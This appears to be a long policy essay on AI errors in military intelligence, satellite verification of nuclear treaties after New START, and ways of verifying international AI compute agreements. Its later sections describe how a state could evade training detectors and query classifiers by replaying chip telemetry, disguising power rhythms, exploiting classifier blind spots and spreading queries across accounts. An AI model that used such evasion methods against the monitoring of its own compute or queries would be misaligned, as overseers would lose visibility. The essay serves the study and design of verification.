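The commander therefore receives the report without a false-alarm rate. Even a very low rate could cause trouble at the scale the Pentagon plans. In a January 2026 memo on its AI strategy, quoted by CNN, the Pentagon promises to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. If each of them asked one question a day, and one answer in a million falsely reported something alarming, there would be three false alarms a day. Most would probably not be passed on, but an alarming mistake is more likely than a dull one to be sent up the chain of command, because it seems to call for action.

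Combining sources creates a further difficulty, because the strength of the evidence depends on whether the sources are independent. Bayes' rule can be written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of source 1 × strength of source 2

Suppose the chance that the ship carried weapons components was 1 in 100 before any evidence came in, and that a news story and an intercept were each 10 times more likely if it did than if it did not. If the two sources are independent, together they raise the chance to about 50%. If the journalist got the story from someone who had seen the intercept, the story adds nothing and the chance is only about 9%. Readers of a paragraph that merges the two sources can't tell which figure applies.

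### What the published guessing rates measure

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes figures on how often they guess when they don't know a fact. In its AA-Omniscience test, a model can answer a question or decline to. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

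The rate varies widely between leading models, which makes it useful to anyone choosing a model for intelligence work.

But a model with a high hallucination rate can still get most of its answers right. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first answers 90 correctly, gets 6 of the other 10 wrong and declines to answer the rest, so its hallucination rate is 60%. The second answers 40 correctly, gets 6 of the other 60 wrong and declines to answer the rest, so its rate is 10%. About 6% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 13% of the second's.

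The test also differs from the analyst's task, because it uses factual questions, whereas the analyst's chatbot had to interpret records. A model that readily answers "I don't know" when it lacks a fact may still misread a manifest or connect two unrelated records. A test for this job would give models real manifests and intercepts, some of them harmless but suspicious-looking, and count how often the models reported a danger that the records did not support. The published rates also cannot explain the spring incident, since nobody has said publicly which model the analyst used.

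### Checks that could have caught the error

*Source tracing* means linking each claim in a report to the passage that supports it. With such links, an officer who read that the ship carried nuclear components could have checked the manifest and found no such entry if the chatbot had invented the cargo. If the chatbot had read too much into a real entry, the link would have helped only a reader who knew what the item was normally used for. A conclusion drawn from two records may not appear in either, so the report should label it as an inference and show both records.

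A link shows only that a passage exists, so someone still has to check whether it supports the claim. Software could do a first check, but a second language model might misread the passage in the same way as the one that wrote the report. An officer who is not cleared to see the intercepts cannot open links to them, so someone with access would have to read them and take responsibility for the claim.

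Another analyst could also read the original records and write down a conclusion before seeing the chatbot's, because people are easily drawn to an answer they have already seen. Missile-warning crews face the same risk. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking their output and relied on it even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The article also describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and reinforces their existing beliefs. An analyst who asked whether a cargo *might* be nuclear could therefore get a more worrying answer than one who asked what it was. A colleague who only proofread the finished report would probably have missed the mistake, since the text may have been clear.

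Labelling AI-made text would be the easiest measure. With a label, officers would have known at once that AI had written the report, which they discovered only just before the operation. But officials want to use AI in nearly every part of intelligence work, and a label would be much less useful once most reports carried one. Labels should therefore specify what the AI did, because a report in which a chatbot shortened an analyst's paragraphs deserves much less suspicion than one in which it identified the cargo.

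Investigators would also need the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers. Wilkinson reports that the US National Archives tells agencies to keep records of AI use when they rely on it to make decisions. Each agency decides when a use has become important enough to record, so an analyst's early questions may not be kept.

### No common standard

Officials told CNN that American agencies have no common standards for verifying what these tools produce. Different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety rules, so reliability varies widely. An officer who receives a report from another command may not know which tool its author used or what checks that command requires.

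The senators want strong professional standards to ensure that no distributed intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. According to IANS, they also criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25 and for treating governance requirements as obstacles to adopting AI. Their concern is reasonable, but no standard can guarantee zero errors, and analysts made mistakes long before they had AI. A more workable rule would require more checking when an error could have worse consequences. A summary of shipping news could go out with a label, while a claim that might lead to the use of force would need a named person who had read the original records.

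### The case for speed

Officials who want AI adopted quickly argue that the United States could one day fight China, and that an opponent with faster analysis could stay ahead. The volume of data is also a problem. Fortune (2024) describes a 2019 operation, Sable Spear, in which the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases. Brian Drake, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI, said the work would have been impossible without it. Rhombus later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast, though impressive, is little evidence of reliability without a record of how the firm's other forecasts turned out.

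Slow or disconnected systems can also kill people. In February 2026 an American missile strike hit an Iranian school and killed about 120 children. Investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that military systems had not exchanged data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software that brings scattered records together might have shown that note to the people choosing targets. In the ship incident, software did bring such records together, but it drew a false conclusion from them. The military has good reason to want its records connected, but it is much easier to check whether software has found a relevant record than whether it has interpreted several records correctly, because a person can open the record and see if it is relevant.

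Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, but the war was still going on nearly nine months after it began. Some of CNN's sources also said that the pressure to produce intelligence faster was leading to mistakes.

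The decision about the ship was probably not very urgent. A missile-warning crew has minutes to decide, but a cargo ship travelling at 20 knots covers only about 37 kilometres in an hour. Forces could have moved into position while someone read the manifest, and an hour's delay would have mattered only if the ship was about to reach port. CNN did not report its destination.

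## Satellite monitoring after New START, and why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could check each other's nuclear forces directly by choosing a missile and counting its warheads. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose that satellites take over much of this work. Whether that is possible depends partly on what satellites can see and partly on what states are willing to show. A state may show less as its rival gets better at drawing conclusions from satellite images.

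### What the treaty let each side check

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers altogether. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At an operating base, the inspectors picked a missile, and the host showed them its front section with a cover over the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared their count with the number the host had declared for that missile.

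New START's rules left gaps. Inspectors could not enter warhead stores, and the treaty did not limit short-range weapons. After inspectors announced which base they would visit, the host had an hour to lock it down. American inspectors observed that this often gave Russia time to drive its mobile launchers away.

Most of the checks stopped years before the treaty expired:

| What the treaty provided | When it stopped |
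|---|---|
| Inspections | None since 2021, and probably none since the pandemic began in March 2020 |
| Russian notifications when a missile or launcher moved or changed status | February 28, 2023 |
| Full data on forces and bases, exchanged every March and September | March 2023 |
| American notifications, and American flight data from missile launches | June 1, 2023 |
| The numerical limits, and the ban on interfering with satellite observation | February 5, 2026 |

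President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid. According to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023), the United States justified ending its own notifications on the grounds that Russia had sent none since the suspension. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that the United States described its countermeasures as reversible and kept giving notice of missile launches under separate agreements.

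In September 2025, Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year, but President Trump turned the offer down. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), written after the treaty expired, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026).

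### Opening a silo for a passing satellite

Arms-control treaties have long relied on satellites, mostly by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's. Morić and Korda, of Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, want states to assist this monitoring as well. The inspecting state would name a silo and a time window, and the inspected state would open the silo door as the satellite passed overhead. The two sides would also resume exchanging data and notifications, so that each could compare the images with the other's declarations.

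SALT II is a precedent for a treaty without regular inspections. The US Senate never ratified this arms treaty, signed in 1979, but both sides observed it until 1986 and used satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. Morić and Korda also cite the State Department, which judged with high confidence in January 2025, nearly two years after Russia's suspension, that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This is good evidence that a state can keep track of launchers without inspectors, but weaker evidence about warheads, because crews can add a few to missiles already in their silos. The department also presumably drew on secret intelligence, not only satellite pictures.

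The proposal would work better for some weapons than for others:

| What the inspecting state wants to count | What satellites could see | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Silos and submarine tubes | Construction, loading and, with the doors open, the inside | Whether an object inside is a missile or a dummy |
| Heavy bombers | Shape, size and a painted code | Which weapons they would carry |
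| Mobile launchers | Marked vehicles at their base | The total number, since some are on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Uncovered re-entry vehicles | Whether each one is nuclear or a decoy |
| Warheads in storage | Vehicle tracks and disturbed ground near the bunkers | How many are inside, and whether a few have moved |

Silos are the easiest to find. Each American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres wide, so digging it left around 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, independent analysts using commercial satellite images found hundreds of new Chinese silos within two months. Loading a missile is also conspicuous because it requires cranes and support vehicles. Sandia National Laboratories estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 took about 12 hours, so the inspecting state would need a picture more often than every 12 hours to be sure of catching it.

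Looking into an open silo requires sharper pictures. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or water seals. Each pixel in such images covers about 30 centimetres. American spy satellites can resolve 10 centimetres or less, as outsiders learned when Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch in 2019. For now, pictures clear enough to settle whether a silo is loaded would probably have to come from spy satellites. This weakens one attraction of the proposal, which is that a state could publish commercial pictures to support an accusation without revealing what its spy satellites can do. The inspected state could help by lighting the silo, painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour or putting a radar reflector in each empty silo.

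AI would do the routine work of finding, classifying and counting bombers in radar images. When the sky was clear, a satellite with an ordinary camera would read the code on each bomber. The code helps guard against disguises that fool the classifier, but only for aircraft the software has already found. Two bombers could also carry the same code, and the inspecting state would notice only if it photographed both at nearly the same time.

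Other software would look for activity around warhead stores. It would compare the phase of radar echoes from two satellite passes, which can reveal changes in the ground of a few millimetres under good conditions. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, so that a truck would leave a trace. They illustrate the technique with vehicle tracks near a Russian base and at an electricity substation in Canada, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates for either this technique or the bomber-counting software.

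### The objection about warheads

The oldest objection to treaties without inspectors is that nobody can verify how many warheads a country has. *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper from the 1980s, explains that the SALT treaties counted launchers because Moscow refused the inspections needed to verify warhead numbers.

One answer is a counting rule, which assigns a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type. New START used a similar rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead. For missiles, such a rule can be badly wrong. If 400 missiles each carry one warhead but have room for three, a rule of one per missile would let the owner add 800 warheads without changing the official total. A rule of three per missile would overcount the current warheads by 800.

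Morić and Korda also suggest removing a missile's cover so that a satellite can count the re-entry vehicles. A decoy would count as a warhead, so the count would be an upper limit on the number of warheads. The owner could still add warheads after the satellite had gone, and the inspecting state would catch this only if it later chose that missile again.

The best argument for the satellites is that they could check more missiles than inspectors can. A New START inspection counted the warheads on one missile, and each side could make only ten of these inspections a year. Satellite checks would disrupt a base less, so a treaty could allow more of them. Suppose that 5% of a state's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared, and that each check picks a missile at random. Ten inspections that never miss an extra warhead would have a 40% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95¹⁰),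 while forty satellite checks that recognise only half of the violations would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰). The satellite figure assumes that the satellites' mistakes are independent, which they would not be if one method of hiding warheads worked every time.

The inspected state can also learn from cooperation what the other side can see, which makes cheating easier. In 1979 U.S. officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites, and congressional leaders asked whether satellites could still verify SALT II.

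### The access needed and the access tolerated

Even a state that is not cheating can have good reasons to hide what is in its silos. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) builds on a theory that Vaynman developed with Andrew Coe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In that theory, an agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but information that proves compliance can also help a rival in a war. For example, a state that lets inspectors confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also shows them where the base is, which makes it a target.

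The theory involves two thresholds. The *access needed* is the least access that lets the inspecting state detect a dangerous violation in time. The *access tolerated* is the most that the inspected state can allow before the loss of security outweighs the benefit of the agreement. A deal is possible only if the access needed is no greater than the access tolerated. In a treaty like New START, each side inspects the other, so this must be true in both directions.

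Suppose that access runs from 0 to 100. These figures are invented:

| | Access needed | Access tolerated | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old analysis | 40 | 45 | 40 to 45 |
| Better analysis | 30 | 25 | None |
| Better analysis limited to signs of cheating | 30 | 45 | 30 to 45 |

The better software gets more information out of each picture, so the inspecting state needs less access. But it also reveals more about the base's routines and weak points, so the inspected state now accepts less access than the inspecting state needs, and a deal that was possible before no longer is.

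Whether this happens depends on which kind of information grows faster:

access needed = evidence required ÷ evidence gained per unit of access

access tolerated = secrets the state can afford to lose ÷ secrets lost per unit of access

In the example, each unit of access yields a third more evidence but reveals 80% more secrets. If both had risen by a third, the access tolerated would have fallen only to about 34, and a deal would still have been possible. Because the old thresholds left some room, a deal would have been possible even if secrets had grown up to 12.5% faster than evidence.

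No government can measure these quantities precisely, and an inspected state has to guess how good its rival's software is. Vaynman points out that the inspected state may fear espionage even when the rival is collecting nothing extra. A rumour about new software can therefore reduce the access that the inspected state will tolerate.

### When new technology helps

For any new monitoring technology, Vaynman asks whether a state can use it without its rival's permission, whether both sides can control and prove what it collects, and whether it makes hiding easier.

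Satellites are useful for verifying treaties because they need no permission. They already photograph military bases, so using the same pictures for this purpose exposes nothing new. Sharper and more frequent pictures widen the range of weapons that states can limit without inspectors. If the pictures are commercial, a government that accuses another of cheating can also show its evidence to everyone.

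Vaynman uses the term *demonstrable control* for the ability to control and prove what an instrument collects, and illustrates it with a human inspector. The host can decide when the inspector arrives and which rooms to open, and can confiscate any notes, but it cannot control where the inspector looks or what the inspector remembers. With a fixed camera, the two sides can agree on the view and the resolution. Drones offer much less demonstrable control because they can change course and photograph something outside the agreement.

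Most concealment technologies both help and hinder agreement on inspections. They make violations easier to hide, so the inspecting state needs more access, but they also protect unrelated secrets, so the inspected state can tolerate more access.

Vaynman concludes that AI will make agreements less likely overall. It should help a state sort its own satellite pictures, but in agreed inspections the inspecting state would have to show what its software can infer. That could reveal how the software works, and the same methods may serve other military purposes. She wrote in 2021, and models have since become far better at combining scattered information, which makes the concern about secrets more serious. She suggests that rivals build a narrow tool together from the start, so that both know its limits.

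By these criteria, the satellite proposal is strongest in counting silos and parked bombers, which requires no permission. It is weaker where the host must agree to open doors and uncover warheads, because the conflict between transparency and security returns. That conflict is mild, since the host decides how long the door stays open and a camera in orbit can see only limited detail. Morić and Korda slightly overstate this limit when they write that a satellite could not measure a re-entry vehicle. An image with 10-centimetre resolution would show the rough size of an object a metre or two long, but American agencies have already published much clearer photographs of such objects. Other countries' satellites could also look into an open silo, so the two sides would keep the time of the opening secret and its duration short.

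Mobile launchers are the hardest case because they survive by hiding. Morić and Korda would sensibly let crews cover or remove the markings before going on patrol. However, clear pictures from the base would also be excellent training material for a classifier that searches for the same launchers in a forest. A country that relies on mobile missiles might reasonably tolerate very few such pictures.

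### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). An inspection could show whether a signal came from an underground test or an earthquake, but it also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The talks failed, so the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

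The two numbers, seven for the access needed and three for the access tolerated, were bargaining positions, so the real limits may have been closer together. According to Daley, each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so agreeing on five might not have produced a treaty.

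The science still affected what an inspection was worth. Suppose that a state carries out one hidden test a year and that inspectors choose sites at random from a list of unexplained seismic events:

| Unexplained events | Chance of finding the test with three inspections | Chance with seven |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% |

With 100 unexplained events, the Soviet offer and the American demand both gave very poor chances. With four events, the Soviet offer would have given a better chance than the American demand did with ten events. Better seismology therefore reduces the access needed for verification. It hardly affects how much access states will tolerate, because a seismometer in another country reveals little else about a military site. Vaynman expects this kind of improvement to help.

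### Do the problems feed one another?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that AI makes these familiar problems reinforce one another. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use this uncertainty to demand better proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because software that is better at finding violations is also better at finding secrets, including in old data that the other side has kept. Daley developed the argument to analyze an agreement to declare large AI training runs, but he drew it from the history of nuclear arms control and it can be tested against that history.

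Even a fairly weak feedback of this kind could destroy an agreement. Take the earlier thresholds of 40 and 45, and suppose that a spy scandal reduces the access tolerated by 4 points, to 41. A deal is still possible. Now suppose that for every point of access lost, the inspecting state demands half a point more, and that for every extra point demanded, the inspected state offers half a point less. The cuts in access are then 4 points, 1 point, a quarter of a point and so on:

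total cut = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.3 points

The access tolerated falls to about 39.7 and the access needed rises to about 42.7, so a deal is no longer possible. If each reaction were as large as the one that provoked it, the process would never settle. Nobody has measured how strong these reactions are in practice.

Of the argument's steps, history best supports the claim that politics decides how much proof is enough. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass wrote that judgements about violations cannot be separated from the political atmosphere. Morić and Korda similarly write that New START's negotiators judged 18 inspections a year sufficient, but that the number was "neither sacred nor immutable".

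Fear of espionage has also reduced access. In November 2020, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory. One American argument for leaving was that Russia was using the flights to study critical infrastructure. When Putin suspended New START, he accused the United States of trying to get to Russia's nuclear facilities while seeking Russia's strategic defeat. Neither case shows that better analysis led a state to restrict access, because the Open Skies flights used ordinary aircraft with agreed sensors and Putin was speaking during a war.

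There is little evidence from New START's last years that losing access led to higher demands. In January 2025, American officials could still say with high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits. They did want more intrusive checks in a successor treaty, but this seems to be partly because they also wanted it to cover stored warheads and short-range weapons.

States can also come to tolerate more access. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* argues that more than 30 years of inspections taught both sides how to protect their secrets during visits. They then accepted procedures under New START that neither would probably have allowed during the Cold War. In the arithmetic above, the same feedback would enlarge a 4-point rise in the access tolerated. The New START experience therefore suggests that the danger Daley describes is real, but that states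 have sometimes avoided it through practice.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is to have monitoring equipment separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check what was collected and kept. This is the case in the last row of the table of thresholds, where better analysis reveals only signs of cheating. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown filterability would work against a determined state, and that it could not limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

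Daley also assumes that both sides want an agreement, and in late 2026 the lack of that desire is the larger obstacle. On November 19 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Trump said that morning that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. Vedomosti's *Ryabkov* (2026) reports that the next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the conditions for formal disarmament talks did not yet exist. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year, though, to discuss the alleged Chinese nuclear tests.

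## Monitoring a rival's AI data centres

Unlike a missile silo, an AI data centre can serve many purposes. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence, and the building looks the same in satellite images whichever they are doing. A state that wants to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement on AI therefore has to find the rival's chips and learn what they are computing.

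Daley describes a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. *Training* means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data, while *inference* means running the finished model to answer queries. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

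No such treaty exists, but researchers have been designing ways to check compliance with one for several years. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the training described in the transcript produced the saved weights. Later designs do more of the checking outside the chips, because rival states may be unable to trust one another's hardware.

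### Finding undeclared sites

Parshall (2026) writes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that satellites can readily detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. A very large training run spread over two years would need about 32 megawatts and about 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A developer can make the run harder to detect by splitting it among many small sites that exchange results only occasionally.

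Parshall asks how small an AI site could be and still be detected through the electricity grid. The smallest he considers has 16 H100 chips, the most that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would allow without registration. With its servers and cooling, such a site uses about 26 kilowatts, roughly the same as 20 American households, and it runs day and night. Most businesses close at night, so their power use rises and falls. In a sample of 796 larger commercial buildings, only six used power almost as steadily as an AI site would.

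Electricity companies already find hidden users of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers stole power at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the power reaching customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A small AI site behind the meter of a much larger power user would not show up this way, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 visits, roughly as many as the American workplace-safety agency makes each year. A single site with 20,000 chips would be easier to find, because only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to conceal it.

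These estimates apply to a government searching its own territory for a private violator. A state hiding a training run could falsify its utilities' data, so a foreign inspectorate would probably need its own meters at the substations. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. For newer chips, they could instead verify rough locations by timing replies to signals from servers in known places, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere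 else. Chips sold before tracking began are another gap. Shavit noted in 2023 that there were already hundreds of thousands of them, which limits how small a secret training run inspectors could hope to rule out.

### What each layer takes on trust

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The technical layers differ in what the inspecting state has to trust:

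| Layer | What it can establish | What the inspecting state has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and grid data | Where large or unusually steady users of power are | Its own satellites, and electricity meters that the rival may control |
| Chip inventories | How many chips there are, and where | Supply records and cameras or, for remote checks, the key in each chip |
| Logs made by the chips | What each chip did | The chip, its maker and everyone who handled it |
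| Power meters outside the chips | Whether the load looks like training | The meter and its position on the cable |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether the chips did the declared work | Its own tap and computer, simple optical parts and the guards |

Baker and colleagues also propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could start them soonest. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

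The chips are the hardest thing in the table to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the trace elements in its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Some current AI chips offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data secret while a program uses it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this good enough for commercial models but warns that its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China.

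### Taps and recomputed samples

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system in which neither state has to trust the other's chips. The inspecting state puts a tap on the link through which a group of AI servers receives requests and sends answers. The tap turns the traffic into short fingerprints, called hashes, and sends only these out of the building. A glass splitter gives the inspected state an identical copy of the outgoing signal. That state calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

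The inspected state keeps the traffic, and the inspecting state can choose some of the hashes at random at any later time and ask for the data behind them. The data go into an isolated room in the inspected state's facility, where each side has its own computer. Both computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared model on the recorded requests and compare its output with the recorded answers. Nothing leaves the room unless the results of these checks match on both computers. Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if these became practical.

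Both states need to trust only the simple optical parts, which either can examine under a microscope. But the system depends heavily on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable or radio link bypasses the tap. Harack suggests doing the recomputation in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The inspected state's secrets would then leave its own facility, and both states would need confidence in the neutral centre's computers. Scher and Thiergart think that building such a centre could take years.

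Recomputation also needs repeatable results. AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Engineers can fix the order, but a mismatch could still come from a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, a cheating state can pass off violations as faults, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya wants the two states to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, but has not worked out the steps.

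### Recognising training

A classifier that could recognise training from a chip's outward behaviour would reveal much less than recorded traffic. Three groups tested this in 2026, and each also tried to deceive its own classifier:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use.
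- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures a whole facility.

| Experiment | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of classifications correct | 43–87% of training detected |
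| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% correct | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute periods detected, and 87% of runs within a day |

The chips' own readings are the easiest to collect, but the operator controls the software that reports them. The operator could replay readings from permitted work while the chips trained a model, and no improvement to the classifier would reveal this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will protect the readings. Their classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, if a data centre had 10,000 chips doing only permitted work, about 300 would be wrongly flagged at any moment. Inspectors could lower that number by accepting more missed training. More encouragingly, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training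 spread over several chips, and a large run needs thousands of chips.

An outside probe is much harder to fool, because the operator has to change the work itself. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, such changes slowed training by 28% to 69%. They designed the extra rule after seeing that the hardest disguise often worked, so the 98% figure is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has tried.

A facility's power meter can detect training because the chips work in step. About once a second, they switch from computing to exchanging results, which uses less power. The simulated detector looks for this rhythm and tracks it if it drifts. The best disguise made the rhythm irregular without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a small real training run, the operator needed 93% more computation to get an equally good model. A state might well accept the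 extra computation to keep a military model secret.

Some permitted work draws power in a similar rhythm and would cause false alarms. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that total energy use narrows the amount of hidden computation only to a range.

Inspectors could avoid some of this uncertainty by making training impractical on chips declared for inference. Groups of chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, whereas inference sends only short pieces of text in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training one large Llama model in the usual way requires about 1.5 million times as much traffic between groups as serving text. They assume that better methods could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, but training would still need about 150 times as much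 traffic as serving text. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second would allow text and slow even this efficient training by a factor of about 100. It would also rule out most images and video. Loading the model through such a link would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to lift the limit occasionally.

A limit on traffic works only while training and inference remain distinct. Developers may come to use most of their computation to run models that produce training data, which the limit would hardly affect. Models can also become more capable without new training by computing for longer before they answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governance may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference. In that case, an agreement might have to cover what people ask models to do.

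### Screening a billion queries

Cankaya gives covert influence campaigns and fraud as examples of uses that states might ban. A classifier could read each query and flag those that seemed forbidden. Suppose it is very poor at this and catches a forbidden query only 1% of the time. If a violator sends 500 such queries and each has a separate 1% chance of setting off a flag, then:

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

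So even a poor classifier seems good enough to detect a violator who needs many queries, but false flags are a more obvious problem. If the classifier wrongly flags one permitted query in a million and people send a billion a day, it will raise 1,000 false flags a day. If the violator sends all 500 queries in one day, the classifier will flag about five of them, and only about 0.5% of that day's flags will be real. Someone would also have to open 1,000 innocent and possibly confidential queries every day.

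Reviewers could do better by looking for several flags from one account. An innocent user who sends 500 queries has about a one in 2,000 chance of a single false flag, so five flags would stand out. But a violator could spread its queries over many accounts, and a state that runs the data centre could create as many as it liked.

The 99.3% figure is much less secure than it looks, because it assumes that the classifier's chance of missing one query doesn't depend on whether it missed the others. Suppose instead that forbidden queries come in 100 equally common styles, and that the classifier always catches one style and never the other 99. It would still catch 1% of the forbidden queries in a test set that represents every style equally. But a violator that picks a style at random and keeps to it has a 99% chance of escaping, whether it sends 500 queries or 500,000. A violator that has tested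 the styles beforehand will always escape. More generally, if there is a 30% chance that the violator has found a blind spot, the chance of catching it can't rise above 70%, however many queries it sends.

Kimpson and colleagues' simulation contains a blind spot of this kind. Their detector caught the best disguise in 27% of five-minute periods, yet 13% of the disguised runs escaped detection for a full day. If the misses had been independent, each run would have set off about 78 flags over the day's 288 periods, compared with about three at an innocent facility, and none would have escaped. But at certain rhythms, the detector flagged training in only 1% to 7% of periods, compared with 1% for innocent work. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would never have caught them. The simulation chose the rhythms at random. An operator who knew about the blind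 spot could try to train at one of those rhythms every time, so the 87% detected within a day may be too optimistic.

Random recomputation is better protected, because the inspectors choose what to check after the records are fixed. If 1% of the recorded work is undeclared training and they recompute 500 pieces at random, they have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one piece of it. The arithmetic is the same as for the queries, but here the draws are independent because the inspectors choose at random, and the violator cannot influence their choice. The figure holds only if all the work passes through the tap. Recomputation alone also cannot expose a forbidden use of an approved model, because the recomputed answer will match the record. A classifier still has to recognise the query as forbidden.

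### Who may see the classifier

The inspected state has good reasons to insist on examining the classifier before it processes any data. A program meant to flag fraud could also flag military research, and the rival would learn from each flag where to look. The inspected state also needs to know what counts as suspicious to contest a false accusation.

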